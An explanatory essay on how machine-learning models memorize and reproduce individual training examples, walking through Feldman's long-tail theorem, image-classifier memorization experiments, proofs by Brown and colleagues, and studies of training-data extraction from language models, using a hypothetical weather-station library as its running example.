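# Rare tasks and the copying of individual training examples

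## Memorizing, copying and three meanings of rare

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a text will continue. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, the usual layout of a business letter, or how a loop works in a Python program. It also learns some details that are specific to single texts in the collection, which researchers call memorization. Memorization comes up most often in disputes over copyright and privacy, but it can also affect what people get when they ask a model for something unusual.

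In a made-up example of such a request, the owner of a weather station discontinued years ago asks a model for a Python script to read its memory. Only one small library (a package of ready-made code) works with the device, and a single web page documents that library. The model was trained on that page, among billions of others. It could output the page's sample script word for word. It could write its own script, using function names that appear only on that page but organizing the program differently. Or it could guess and call a plausible function that does not exist.

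A request like this is a rare task, meaning that few of the model's training texts bear on it, and the prompt that poses it is a niche prompt. Some readers of the research on memorization expect the model to respond with a word-for-word copy, since it has only one text to go on. They can cite *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which proved that on data with many rare kinds of case, a learner must memorize individual examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. However, the theorem uses "memorize" in a narrow sense, and "rare" has at least three meanings in the discussion around it.

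### From training text to output

A model learns from its training data, and each item in that data is a training example. What counts as an example depends on the model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model for which each example was a web page. For image generators, each example is a picture with its caption.

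Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token prediction, the model assigns, at each position in a document, a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to raise the probability of the token that really came next. It rewards a correct prediction equally whether the token follows from grammar or the model has memorized it, and Carlini and colleagues observe that the "optimal" solution would be to memorize what follows every opening in the training data. GPT-2 was far from doing this, since its loss, the measure of prediction error, was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless extracted 604 memorized passages from it after checking only 1,800 candidates by hand. So a small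 average difference in loss does not rule out that the model has memorized a few pages almost completely.

To produce text, a second procedure picks one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token: after "once upon a", that is presumably "time". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Under sampling, the chance that a passage $y$ of $\ell$ tokens follows a prompt $p$ is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given everything before it:

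$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model assigns probability 0.9 to each token of a 50-token passage, given the tokens before it, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. Sampling reproduces it with probability 0.9 to the power 50, or about once in 200 tries. A statement that a model "outputs" some text is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the tokens were chosen and how many tries there were.

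### Labels, details and copies

Feldman's theorem concerns classifiers, programs that put a label on an input, such as a species name on a photograph of a bird. His definition of label memorization compares models that had a given example in their training data with models that did not. For a training procedure $A$, a dataset $S$, and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

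where $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example. If models trained with the photograph name the bird correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it manage 20%, the score is 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5.

This takes very little of the model's storage. Recording which of ten thousand species a bird belongs to takes about 13 bits, plus enough information about the bird to recognize it again, while the photograph takes millions of bits. The model can discard details such as the branch the bird sat on and the blur in the corner without affecting its score.

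Whole-example memorization is a much stronger condition, requiring the trained model to hold most of the information in the example, including details irrelevant to the task. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction explicitly. It also mentions nearest-neighbor classifiers, an old method that keeps the entire training set and labels a new input by looking up the closest stored examples. Such a classifier for birds contains every training photograph in full but outputs only species names.

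Copying refers to what a model outputs. In verbatim copying, the model outputs a long passage that exactly matches a training text. Near-verbatim copying allows a few changed, added or missing words. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a common test for near-verbatim copying, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the training text, divides by length, and applies a threshold.

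These three things are more closely linked in a language model than in a bird classifier. Each token is in effect the label for the text before it, so a model that predicted every next token of a page correctly could recite the page. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab, who studied how models reproduce passages such as the opening of the first Harry Potter book, suggest that a model may memorize only some of the tokens and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of the language. Still, the owner of the weather station needs only a few function names and the order in which to call them, and a model could retain those while losing the page's prose, comments and variable names.

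### Extraction and unprompted copying

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing Times articles almost word for word from their openings. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and that ordinary users do not prompt that way. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, wrote to clear up the vocabulary of such disputes. In their terms:

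- Memorization is a property of the model. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.
- Regurgitation happens in the output, whenever a model generates such a copy, whatever the user had in mind.
- Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to get.

Cooper and Grimmelmann use "memorization" to mean something close to whole-example memorization, and a classifier that had only learned one bird's label would not meet their definition. Their best-known illustration comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers typed in the name Ann Graham Lotz and got back a grainier, slightly shifted version of a photograph from the training data, whose caption contained her name. That was extraction, because the researchers were looking for a copy. An admirer who typed the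 same name hoping for a new portrait would have received the same photograph, and this is unprompted copying ("unprompted" in the sense that nobody asked for a copy). Cooper and Grimmelmann do not count four generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford as memorization, because the training data held no such picture, even though the character is recognizable.

The terms for this copying are not settled. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) follow earlier work in reserving "regurgitation" for text obtained by an attack, and call copying without an attack "non-adversarial reproduction". They gave chatbots 3,696 ordinary writing requests and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that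 also appeared on the web, many of them stock phrases. Longer matches were much less common, with about 2.5% of outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

The gap between what a tester can get and what an ordinary user does get shows up more directly where the whole training set is open to search. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three such models. In their extraction test they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document and let it continue. The longest run of tokens that an output shared with the training data then averaged 25 to 32. With natural sentences as prompts, it fell to between 13 and 18. (With no prompt at all, the models reproduced as much as in the extraction test, or more, in three of four pairings of model and training set, but most of that was duplicated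 licenses, code and templates.)

A model can also memorize text and never output it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how probable passages of *The Da Vinci Code* were under Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B, and compared them with passages from a later book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel were more probable than anything in the later book's own prose, which is evidence that the model had memorized them. Only 12.3% of the novel would come out verbatim, with 95% certainty, within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest would take more than 10 to the power 21 attempts.

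A model can also complete a training passage exactly without having memorized it. The Stanford researchers found a list of liver-test abbreviations that occurs once in the training data of Pythia 6.9B and that the model completes exactly. An earlier saved version of the model, from before training had reached that passage, completed it just as well, because the abbreviations have standard expansions. Counterfactual memorization helps identify such cases by measuring how much better models predict a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. Short matches are especially weak evidence of memorization. In Cooper and colleagues' test of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, greedy decoding gave the exact next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, and the rate for articles written after training ended was about a quarter of that.

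### Rare in what sense

The long tail consists of the many kinds of cases that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. In Feldman's bird example, photographs labeled "bird" fall into subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples such as one species seen from one angle. A few subpopulations have thousands of photographs, but a great many have one or none. A rare example is a training example with few or no others like it. The extreme form is a singleton, which is the only example from its subpopulation.

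A rare task is one that people seldom request, but the text about it may still appear many times in the training data. Suppose a thousand software archives mirror the page about the weather-station library. The page is still the only source on its subject, and the request is as niche as before, but the model has now seen the same words a thousand times. That makes the model much more likely to copy them. For image generators, according to *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), heavy duplication appears to be necessary for a picture to be copied, though not sufficient. By one count, almost a third of the two billion images behind the first Stable Diffusion were near duplicates. A finding about subjects with only one source therefore does not carry over to text the model saw only once, or the reverse.

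Counting documents doesn't show how many times a model was trained on a string either. Carlini and colleagues extracted random strings from GPT-2 that each occurred in just one training document. The first string on their list, 87 characters long, occurred 10 times within its document, and others occurred up to 311 times within theirs. Training also passed over the data about 12 times, so the model was trained on the first string roughly 120 times, not once as readers often assume.

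Those random strings are rare in another sense: they are unusual sequences of words or characters that general knowledge of language would not predict. The weather-station page may contain few of them, since everything but its function names may be ordinary English and Python. Unusual strings also don't seem to be easier to memorize. The Stanford researchers found that models in the later stages of training had more trouble memorizing a passage once its tokens had been shuffled. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages that the Pythia models reproduce exactly into text with at least six duplicates, text that follows a template (such as a counting sequence), and everything else. Text with many duplicates made up the majority at every model size. The last group, which is the closest to rare examples, grew from 4.5% of the total in the smallest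 model to 11.3% in the largest, and within it rare tokens made memorization less likely.

A common task can also produce a copy. When Aerni and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku for a tutorial on setting up Nginx, a widely used web server, it wrote 1,024 characters of code that were already on the web.

### The claim in three steps

Some published papers make claims similar to the expectation about the weather-station page. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, write that models seem to have to "incorporate some of the training data more or less as is". The background section of *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of code models, gives exact reproduction of training text as a prominent definition of memorization, and two sentences later cites research on which memorization "may actually be a prerequisite for effective generalization". A reader who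 applies the definition to the later sentence will conclude that good models have to reproduce text exactly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) instead lists label, counterfactual and exact memorization as separate forms. The inference from rare tasks to copies has three steps.

1. Dependence: to be accurate on rare cases, a model must depend on single training examples.
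2. Storage: to depend on a single example, a model must store the example's detail.
3. Copying: when a prompt arrives that matches the example, the stored detail comes out as a copy.

Dependence, storage and copying each need a different kind of evidence. Tests of dependence compare the results of training with and without an example, as in Feldman's definition. Evidence of storage must show how much information about the example the parameters hold. Brown and colleagues prove such results for certain prediction problems, but note that their proofs do not directly show whether an attacker with realistic computing power could recover the data. Copying depends on the decoding method, the number of tries and the prompt, as well as the parameters.

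The phrase "a prompt that matches" is also imprecise, because small changes to a prompt can have large effects on what the model reproduces. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 with greedy decoding continued the number pi correctly for 25 digits, and given "pi is 3.14159" it got 799. Carlini and colleagues found 273 of their memorized passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets of web text. GPT-2 reproduced none of these reliably from the snippet that had first produced it, but it reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained everything that had preceded the passage. Extraction tests typically give the model the exact words that precede a passage, whereas the owner of the weather station describes what the page is about in their own words and quotes none of it.

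## The long-tail theorem and its test on image classifiers

The first step of the claim, dependence, rests mainly on a theorem that Feldman proved to explain a puzzle about image classifiers. They typically get 95% to 100% of their training pictures right but often only 50% to 80% of new ones. To do that well in training, they have to fit even the blurry, bizarre and mislabeled pictures. Textbook theory treats this as overfitting, which developers are supposed to limit with regularization, meaning training methods that penalize complicated solutions. In practice, the most accurate classifiers fit nearly everything anyway. Feldman's explanation is that a strange training picture sometimes resembles pictures the classifier will see later, and the learner can't know in advance which ones do.

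### Useful and useless singletons

The basic version of the model has N subpopulations, each a single point, as if every bird species had only one possible photograph. Each species randomly gets a frequency from a fixed list and, independently, a random label. The learner sees n labeled examples, drawn according to those frequencies, and must then label new ones. It may know the list, but not which species got which frequency. Because the labels and frequencies are independent, the learner can judge how common a species is only from how often it appears in the training data.

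Feldman illustrates the consequences with a world that has only two kinds of species. Suppose there are n = 1,000 training photographs, and half of all birds belong to 500 moderately rare species, each accounting for one bird in a thousand. The other half belong to 500,000 extremely rare species, each accounting for one bird in a million. About 184 of the photographs will be the only one of a moderately rare species, and about 500 will be the only one of an extremely rare species. Knowing the label of a moderately rare species improves the answer on one future bird in a thousand. An extremely rare species will almost certainly never come up again, so its label is nearly useless.

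These 684 singletons look alike in the training data, since each is a species that appeared once. To keep the 184 useful labels, a learner therefore has to keep the 500 useless ones as well. Given the true frequencies, it could drop the useless labels and lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

### The cost of a missed singleton

The main theorem puts a price on each singleton that a learner fails to fit. For any learning procedure $A$,

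$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(A) \;\ge\; \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbf{E}\,[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

The left side is the error rate of $A$ on new examples, averaged over all the ways that the draws could have turned out. The term opt is the lowest error rate that any learner could reach from the same amount of data. This is usually well above zero, because even the best learner has to guess about species it has never seen. The last term counts the singletons that $A$ still mislabels after training on them, and charges $\tau_1$ for each:

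$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}\,[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbf{E}\,[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in n draws with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The formula averages $\alpha$ weighted by this probability (the factor n cancels), so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Among the 684 singletons, 27% come from species with a frequency of one in a thousand and the rest from species too rare to affect the average noticeably, so $\tau_1$ is about 0.00027. Each singleton that the learner gets wrong therefore lowers its accuracy by about 0.027 percentage points on average.

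The proof is short. If a point is in the training data, the learner has seen its label and can avoid a mistake on it. A mistake on a singleton adds that point's frequency to the learner's error, which is $\tau_1$ on average. If a point is not in the training data, every learner has to guess, and how it treated the points it saw doesn't affect how good the best guess is. The best learner therefore repeats every label it has seen and picks the most likely label for everything else. The full theorem has similar terms for mistakes on points seen twice, three times and so on.

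For a more realistic tail, Feldman uses the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Word counts in English roughly follow it. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted adds about 0.47/n to the learner's expected error. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of only 0.09/n, so a typical singleton comes from a subpopulation about five times as common.

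Seventeen percent of the 50,000 training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. Multiplying 8,500 by 0.47/50,000 gives 0.08, so about 8% of new examples fall in subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training data. In Feldman's setting, which has ten equally common labels, a learner that ignores the singletons still guesses one in ten of these new examples correctly. Its extra error is therefore 0.9 times 8%, or 7.2%, close to Feldman's figure of about 7%. With only two labels, it guesses half of them correctly and the extra error is 4%, which matches his figure. The best possible error rates are about 15% with ten labels and 8.5% with two, so not memorizing singletons raises the error rate by almost half in both settings.

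These numbers depend on the shape of the tail. Feldman shows that $\tau_1$ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data in subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. When there is a wide gap in the frequencies around 1/n, ignoring singletons adds negligible error, however many there are. So "rare" in the theorem is relative to the size of the training set, and more data would eliminate the problem only if the tail eventually ended. Feldman also calculates that, with ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations, a learner whose memorization scores cannot exceed 0.5 loses about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy with 10,000 examples and 1.5 points with 50,000. The same arithmetic implies that limits on memorization, including privacy guarantees, reduce accuracy more for small groups.

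Getting a singleton right does not always take memorization. By the definition of the memorization score,

$$\Pr[\text{wrong with the example}] = \Pr[\text{wrong without it}] - \mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)$$

If models trained without a photograph mislabel it 80% of the time, training on it must produce a memorization score of at least 0.75 to bring that down to 5%. If they already mislabel it only 5% of the time, no memorization is needed. The conclusion that accurate learners must memorize therefore holds only for labels that are hard to work out from the rest of the data, either because there is no pattern to find or because finding it would take too much computation. The weather-station owner's request is only partly like this. Nothing else in the training data would reveal what the library's authors called their functions, but thousands of other scripts show how to loop over records and save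 them to a file.

### Real photographs and wrong labels

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the single-point version of the model does not apply to them directly. One can even alter a classifier so that it mislabels all its training photographs but is about as accurate as before on new ones. To rule out such cases, where fitting the training data has no bearing on accuracy, Feldman assumes that a learner treats a training example much as it treats other members of the same subpopulation. He calls this subpopulation coupling. For example, a learner that correctly labels its one training photograph of a kingfisher seen from behind will probably label the next such photograph correctly too.

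A number $\lambda_1$ between 0 and 1 measures how close this match is for singletons, and the penalty for each missed singleton becomes $\lambda_1\tau_1$. When $\lambda_1$ is 1, the learner treats the whole subpopulation identically, and when it is 0, the theorem gives no guarantee. Feldman shows that $\lambda_1$ is 1 for nearest-neighbor classifiers when the subpopulations are well separated. He also proves that it is close to 1 for linear classifiers (which add up weighted features of the input) when the data has many more dimensions than examples and the subpopulations have little in common. For deep neural networks he has only an analogy: the last internal layer behaves somewhat like these simpler methods, so he expects coupling to hold there too. This is the least supported step in applying the theorem to modern systems, and it needs experiments.

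The argument for fitting singletons still holds when some labels are wrong. Suppose a singleton is labeled "wren", and given the rest of the data there is an 80% chance that this is correct and at most a 5% chance for any other label. Fitting "wren" is still the best bet, and not fitting it raises the expected error by $\tau_1$ times the margin of at least 0.75. A good learner therefore memorizes some wrong labels. This doesn't apply to a mislabeled picture from a subpopulation with many examples. If one of 500 near-identical sparrows is labeled "truck", the other 499 make it clear that the label is wrong, and memorizing it can only do harm.

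Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that such theories lump valid rare examples together with errors. They point to signs that might distinguish the two, such as whether independently trained models agree on the example and whether tiny adversarial changes to the picture flip the answer. Feldman's learner cannot use these signs because it has only a count and a label. To the extent that the signs work on real data, an accurate learner could memorize less by skipping some of the useless singletons, but it would still have to memorize the useful ones.

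### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three standard collections of labeled pictures. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most direct way to measure memorization is to leave out each picture in turn and retrain many times without it. For 50,000 pictures and a margin of error of 0.1, this takes about five million training runs.

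They avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for the other two collections. Any given ImageNet picture was then in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from that of about 600. The difference between how often the two sets of models label it correctly is its estimated memorization score. The same models also give the influence of each training picture on each test picture, which is how much more often models label the test picture correctly when the training picture was in their data. By the bound they prove, the typical error of these estimates is at most about 0.05 for ImageNet. (Counterfactual memorization, the measure used for language models, is much the same calculation applied to text.)

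About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures scored 0.3 or higher. Pictures with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 looked odd, ambiguous or mislabeled. When Feldman and Zhang removed the pictures scoring 0.3 or higher and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points.

That gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is narrow. This may be partly because removing a random third of the data also removes about a third of the memorized pictures, including some of the useful singletons. The memorized third also contains mislabeled pictures, which should either not help the model or harm it. A deeper problem is that removal tests measure how much a set of pictures helps the model, but not how. A difficult picture could help by sharpening the general idea of a bobsled instead of by being memorized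 as an exception.

The theory's second prediction is more specific and harder to explain in another way. Many memorized training pictures should each strongly influence some particular test picture, and most such test pictures should depend on a single training picture. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

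| Collection | Pairs | Test pictures involved | Share of test set | Influenced by one training picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which were at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the removed pictures had barely helped on the rest of the test set. This is the best evidence in the study that neural networks couple rare training pictures to similar pictures in the way the theorem assumes, because pictures that improved a network's general concept of a class would have helped on other test pictures too.

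The share of test pictures involved is small, though, especially on ImageNet, and it partly reflects accidents in how people assembled the collections. Very high influences, above 0.4, almost always came from near duplicates or from pictures in the same series of photographs, which ended up in both the training and test data. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the pictures in those pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different series.

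Other features of the method lower the count. The 0.15 threshold, chosen to exclude noise, also excludes weaker influences. The test detects only the effect of removing a single picture, so it may miss a test picture that relies on two similar training pictures, since either one can stand in for the other. For the same reason, a training picture with a near-duplicate in the training set gets a memorization score close to zero. In text, each of a thousand copies of the weather-station page would also score near zero, even though the duplication makes verbatim copying more likely.

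Feldman and Zhang also tested how much memorization happens in the final layer. They took the internal features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the final layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, and only 38 training pictures scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the whole network. The earlier layers had already moved the unusual pictures close to ordinary members of their class, so the final layer was not storing them as individual exceptions.

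The removal test has since given the same result for image encoders, networks that learn without labels to turn pictures into numerical features. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared removing the most memorized pictures from an encoder's training data with removing random ones. Removing the memorized pictures did more damage to later classification and to estimating depth in a scene.

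### Preventing memorization directly

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, kept all the training pictures and tried to stop the network from memorizing them. They gave each picture a second, random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it. Since a random label has no connection to what the picture shows, the extra layer can succeed only if the network's features identify the individual picture. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the layer predicted about 70% of them correctly, although the rest of the network had not been trained on them. They then penalized the network for producing features that let the extra layer succeed.

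On ImageNet, applying the penalty to only the last of twelve layers raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but memorization increased in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues penalized all twelve layers, test accuracy did not improve. The gain therefore does not show that a classifier does better without memorizing, which would go against the theory.

The penalty hurt performance on smaller or more uneven data. Test accuracy fell on CIFAR-100 with two different kinds of network, and the penalty helped on ImageNet only when the network trained on a large fraction of it. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with few pictures in many classes, networks with the penalty could no longer recognize the rare classes. This is what one would expect if memorization helps more when a subpopulation has few examples. When Becker and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels to ImageNet, the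 penalty helped substantially. That also fits Feldman's account, since a mislabeled picture in a large class resembles many correctly labeled ones.

Memorization can also hurt by removing the pressure to learn more general features. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* analyzes networks that rely on a misleading shortcut for most of the data and memorize the exceptions. Say a classifier learns that a bird on water is a duck and memorizes the few ducks photographed on land. Once its training error reaches zero, training no longer pushes it to learn what a duck looks like, so it will fail on the next duck on land. Coupling has broken down here, because memorizing examples from a rare subpopulation did not help the classifier with new ones from the same subpopulation.

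### Sentences instead of pictures

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated part of the test on language. They used DistilBERT, a small language model adapted for classification, on three tasks: deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, whether one sentence follows from another, and which of ten topics a question-and-answer pair belongs to. They estimated memorization with influence functions instead of retraining thousands of models. Influence functions calculate how a model's prediction on an example would change if that example had slightly less weight in training.

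On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The ratio of the two drops is larger than on ImageNet, but the loss of accuracy is smaller. The memorization scores are less reliable than Feldman and Zhang's because influence functions become inaccurate in deep networks, as Li and colleagues note. Zheng and Jiang did not search for matched pairs of training and test sentences, so their results support only the weaker of the two predictions.

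Among the film reviews, the most memorized negative sentences that Zheng and Jiang found tended to contain praise. On average, 36% of their phrases were positive, against 23% for negative sentences in general. One begins with "tremendous promise" and then criticizes the film. When they traced the memorization scores to individual words, the misleading positive words often contributed most. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one highly memorized example required knowing that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano, and that pair of words appeared only twice in the training data. Another required knowing that an iPod is an mp3 player, a pair that appeared once. The model learned small facts about words from these examples and could use them on other sentences, such as any sentence about an iPod, without keeping details like the man or the folding chair.

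### Combining rare features

The iPod example suggests that a model can use a memorized detail in settings unlike the one it came from. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (October 2025) proves a version of this for a simple linear model. Each training example contains a few features with hidden values, and the model is given the features but only the total of their values. The data are like shop receipts that list the items and the total but no individual prices, with some items on hundreds of receipts and others on only one.

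If most receipts contain at most one rare item, we can work out the prices. Common items appear often enough to determine their prices, and subtracting those from a receipt's total leaves the price of the rare item. The proof shows that a model that fits all its training data recovers nearly all the rare features it has seen in this way, including many that occurred only once. It can then predict totals for combinations of rare features that never appeared together. If the totals have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error on a combination of $t$ such features is at most about $\sigma^2 t$.

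An experiment with neural networks gave similar results. The networks were trained to add up the numbers represented by three pictures. Most pictures were ordinary digits, but ten were handwritten characters from another collection, each with its own number, and each appeared in training only once. The test examples contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. Networks that processed the three pictures separately before combining them had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. With strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, the same designs fitted the training data less closely, and their test losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the pictures together from its first layer had a loss of around 23 with or without strong weight decay. Memorizing the characters therefore helped only the networks designed to process the pictures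 separately.

The test used the same pictures of the ten characters as training, only in new combinations, so this experiment does not show that the networks could recognize a fresh drawing of a character they had seen once. (In a separate experiment with rare digits, the test pictures were new, and the networks that processed each picture separately did well there too.) The networks were small and the task was artificial, so the results should not be used to make predictions about large language models. Still, they are a clear counterexample to the idea that a model can use a memorized rare example only by reproducing it, because the correct output was a sum that belonged to no training example containing those two characters.

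### What a learner has to keep

This evidence concerns short outputs such as a species, a sentiment or a total. The theorem proves that accuracy depends on single examples in problems that meet its assumptions, and the experiments show that real classifiers depend on them for a modest share of their accuracy. Neither result shows much about how much of each example a model must store. In the Zipf example, the best learner could keep a list of its 8,500 singletons in about 20 kilobytes, using 16 bits for each subpopulation's number and at most 4 bits for one of ten labels. Recognizing a real photograph's subpopulation takes more than a 16-bit number, but Feldman's theorem puts no lower limit on how much more. Proofs of whole-example memorization, such as those by Brown and colleagues, need a different argument.

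The theorem also assumes that every member of a subpopulation has the same label, which matters for text. If each next token counts as a label, memorizing a token helps to the extent that other texts on the same subject would have the same token in the same place. On the weather-station page, this is true of the function names, which any working script has to use, and of little else.

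## Proofs that a model must store whole training examples

Feldman's theorem sets no minimum on how much of a singleton a learner must store. Brown and colleagues constructed two problems where such a minimum exists, because a single example doesn't reveal which of its details will matter later. They proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy on these problems must store a substantial fraction of all the information in its training data, whatever its algorithm or the form of its model.

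### Predicting the next bit

The first problem is a simplified version of language modeling. Each subpopulation has a reference string of d random bits, which the learner never sees directly. A training example consists of the subpopulation's number, a prefix of its string cut off at a random point, and the next bit as the label. Every copy of the string contains random errors. At test time the learner gets a new prefix, with its own length and errors, and must predict the next bit.

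Suppose a subpopulation has only one training example, which is 500 bits long. The test input might stop after 3 bits or after 420, so the learner might need bit 4 of its example or bit 421 to predict the next bit. It has to produce a model before it knows which bit it will need, so the model must store all 500.

The proof restates this as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice sees the training example and sends Bob a message, which represents the model. Bob sees only the message and the test stretch, and has to name the next bit. If Alice's example extends far enough to include that bit, and neither copy has an error there, the correct answer is the bit in Alice's example. If Bob is nearly always right in these cases, the message must contain nearly all the bits of her example.

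To separate this from ordinary learning, Brown and colleagues measure

$$I(X;M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M,P)$$

where $X$ is the training data, $M$ is the trained model and $P$ is a complete description of the source that the data came from. Here $P$ contains all the reference strings and how common each subpopulation is. $H$ is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to settle something uncertain. Imagine an observer who has $P$ but has never seen the training data. The first term is how many bits this person is missing about the data, and the second is how many are still missing once they have also inspected the model. The difference is what the model reveals about this particular dataset, beyond the facts about its source.

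If one bit in ten is wrong, an observer with the reference string still needs about 0.47 bits per position to locate the errors, or about 235 bits for the 500-bit example. A near-optimal model reveals nearly all of these bits, although the errors are useless for prediction. But if the copies had no errors, the measure would be close to zero even for a model that contained every string in full, because the strings would be facts about the source.

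With n examples and n equally common subpopulations, about 37% of the examples are singletons. As the learner's error rate approaches the best possible, the model must contain nearly all the information about those singletons that is not already in $P$. This amounts to memorizing whole examples, and the total is on the order of nd bits, proportional to the size of the whole dataset.

### What a single example cannot reveal

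The second problem is closer to Feldman's birds. Each example is a list of d yes-or-no features, and its label is the cluster (subpopulation) it belongs to. Each cluster has a small, randomly chosen set of features whose values are the same in all of its examples. The other features are set by coin flips.

In a small version with 12 features, each cluster fixes 3 of them. The learner has one example from a cluster, say 0110 1001 1100, which fits all 220 ways of choosing 3 positions out of 12 equally well. A learner that kept only three features would have a 1 in 220 chance of keeping the right ones. The learner does best by keeping all 12 and assigning a new example to the cluster whose stored example agrees with it in the most places.

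A second example from the cluster would agree with the first on the 3 fixed features and, by chance, on about half of the other 9, leaving 7 or 8 candidates. Each further example removes about half of the remaining false candidates, so after four examples only about one false candidate is left. In the full problem, Brown and colleagues show that about log d examples are enough to identify a cluster's fixed features exactly, and that the learner then needs only a far smaller model.

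With one example per cluster, their theorem again shows that the model must store a number of bits proportional to nd. The result is weaker than the one for the next-bit problem, because their proof technique can't show that the model must store more than about 72% of the bits in the singletons. For this problem, it is only a conjecture that a near-optimal learner must store nearly all of them. The requirement is large partly because there are many clusters. Checking reliably whether a new example is close to one particular stored example takes only about d/log k bits, but with k clusters the learner also has to avoid a false match with each of the others.

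A person who sees a single photograph of a kingfisher knows from other photographs that the branch isn't part of the bird. The problem rules out this kind of knowledge by choosing each cluster's fixed features independently at random. Brown and colleagues call this independence a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. They consider it crucial that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and that the learner can't tell which is which.

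The weather-station page clearly meets the first condition. It only partly meets the second, because a model trained on thousands of other documentation pages has plenty of evidence that new scripts reuse function names but not the author's asides.

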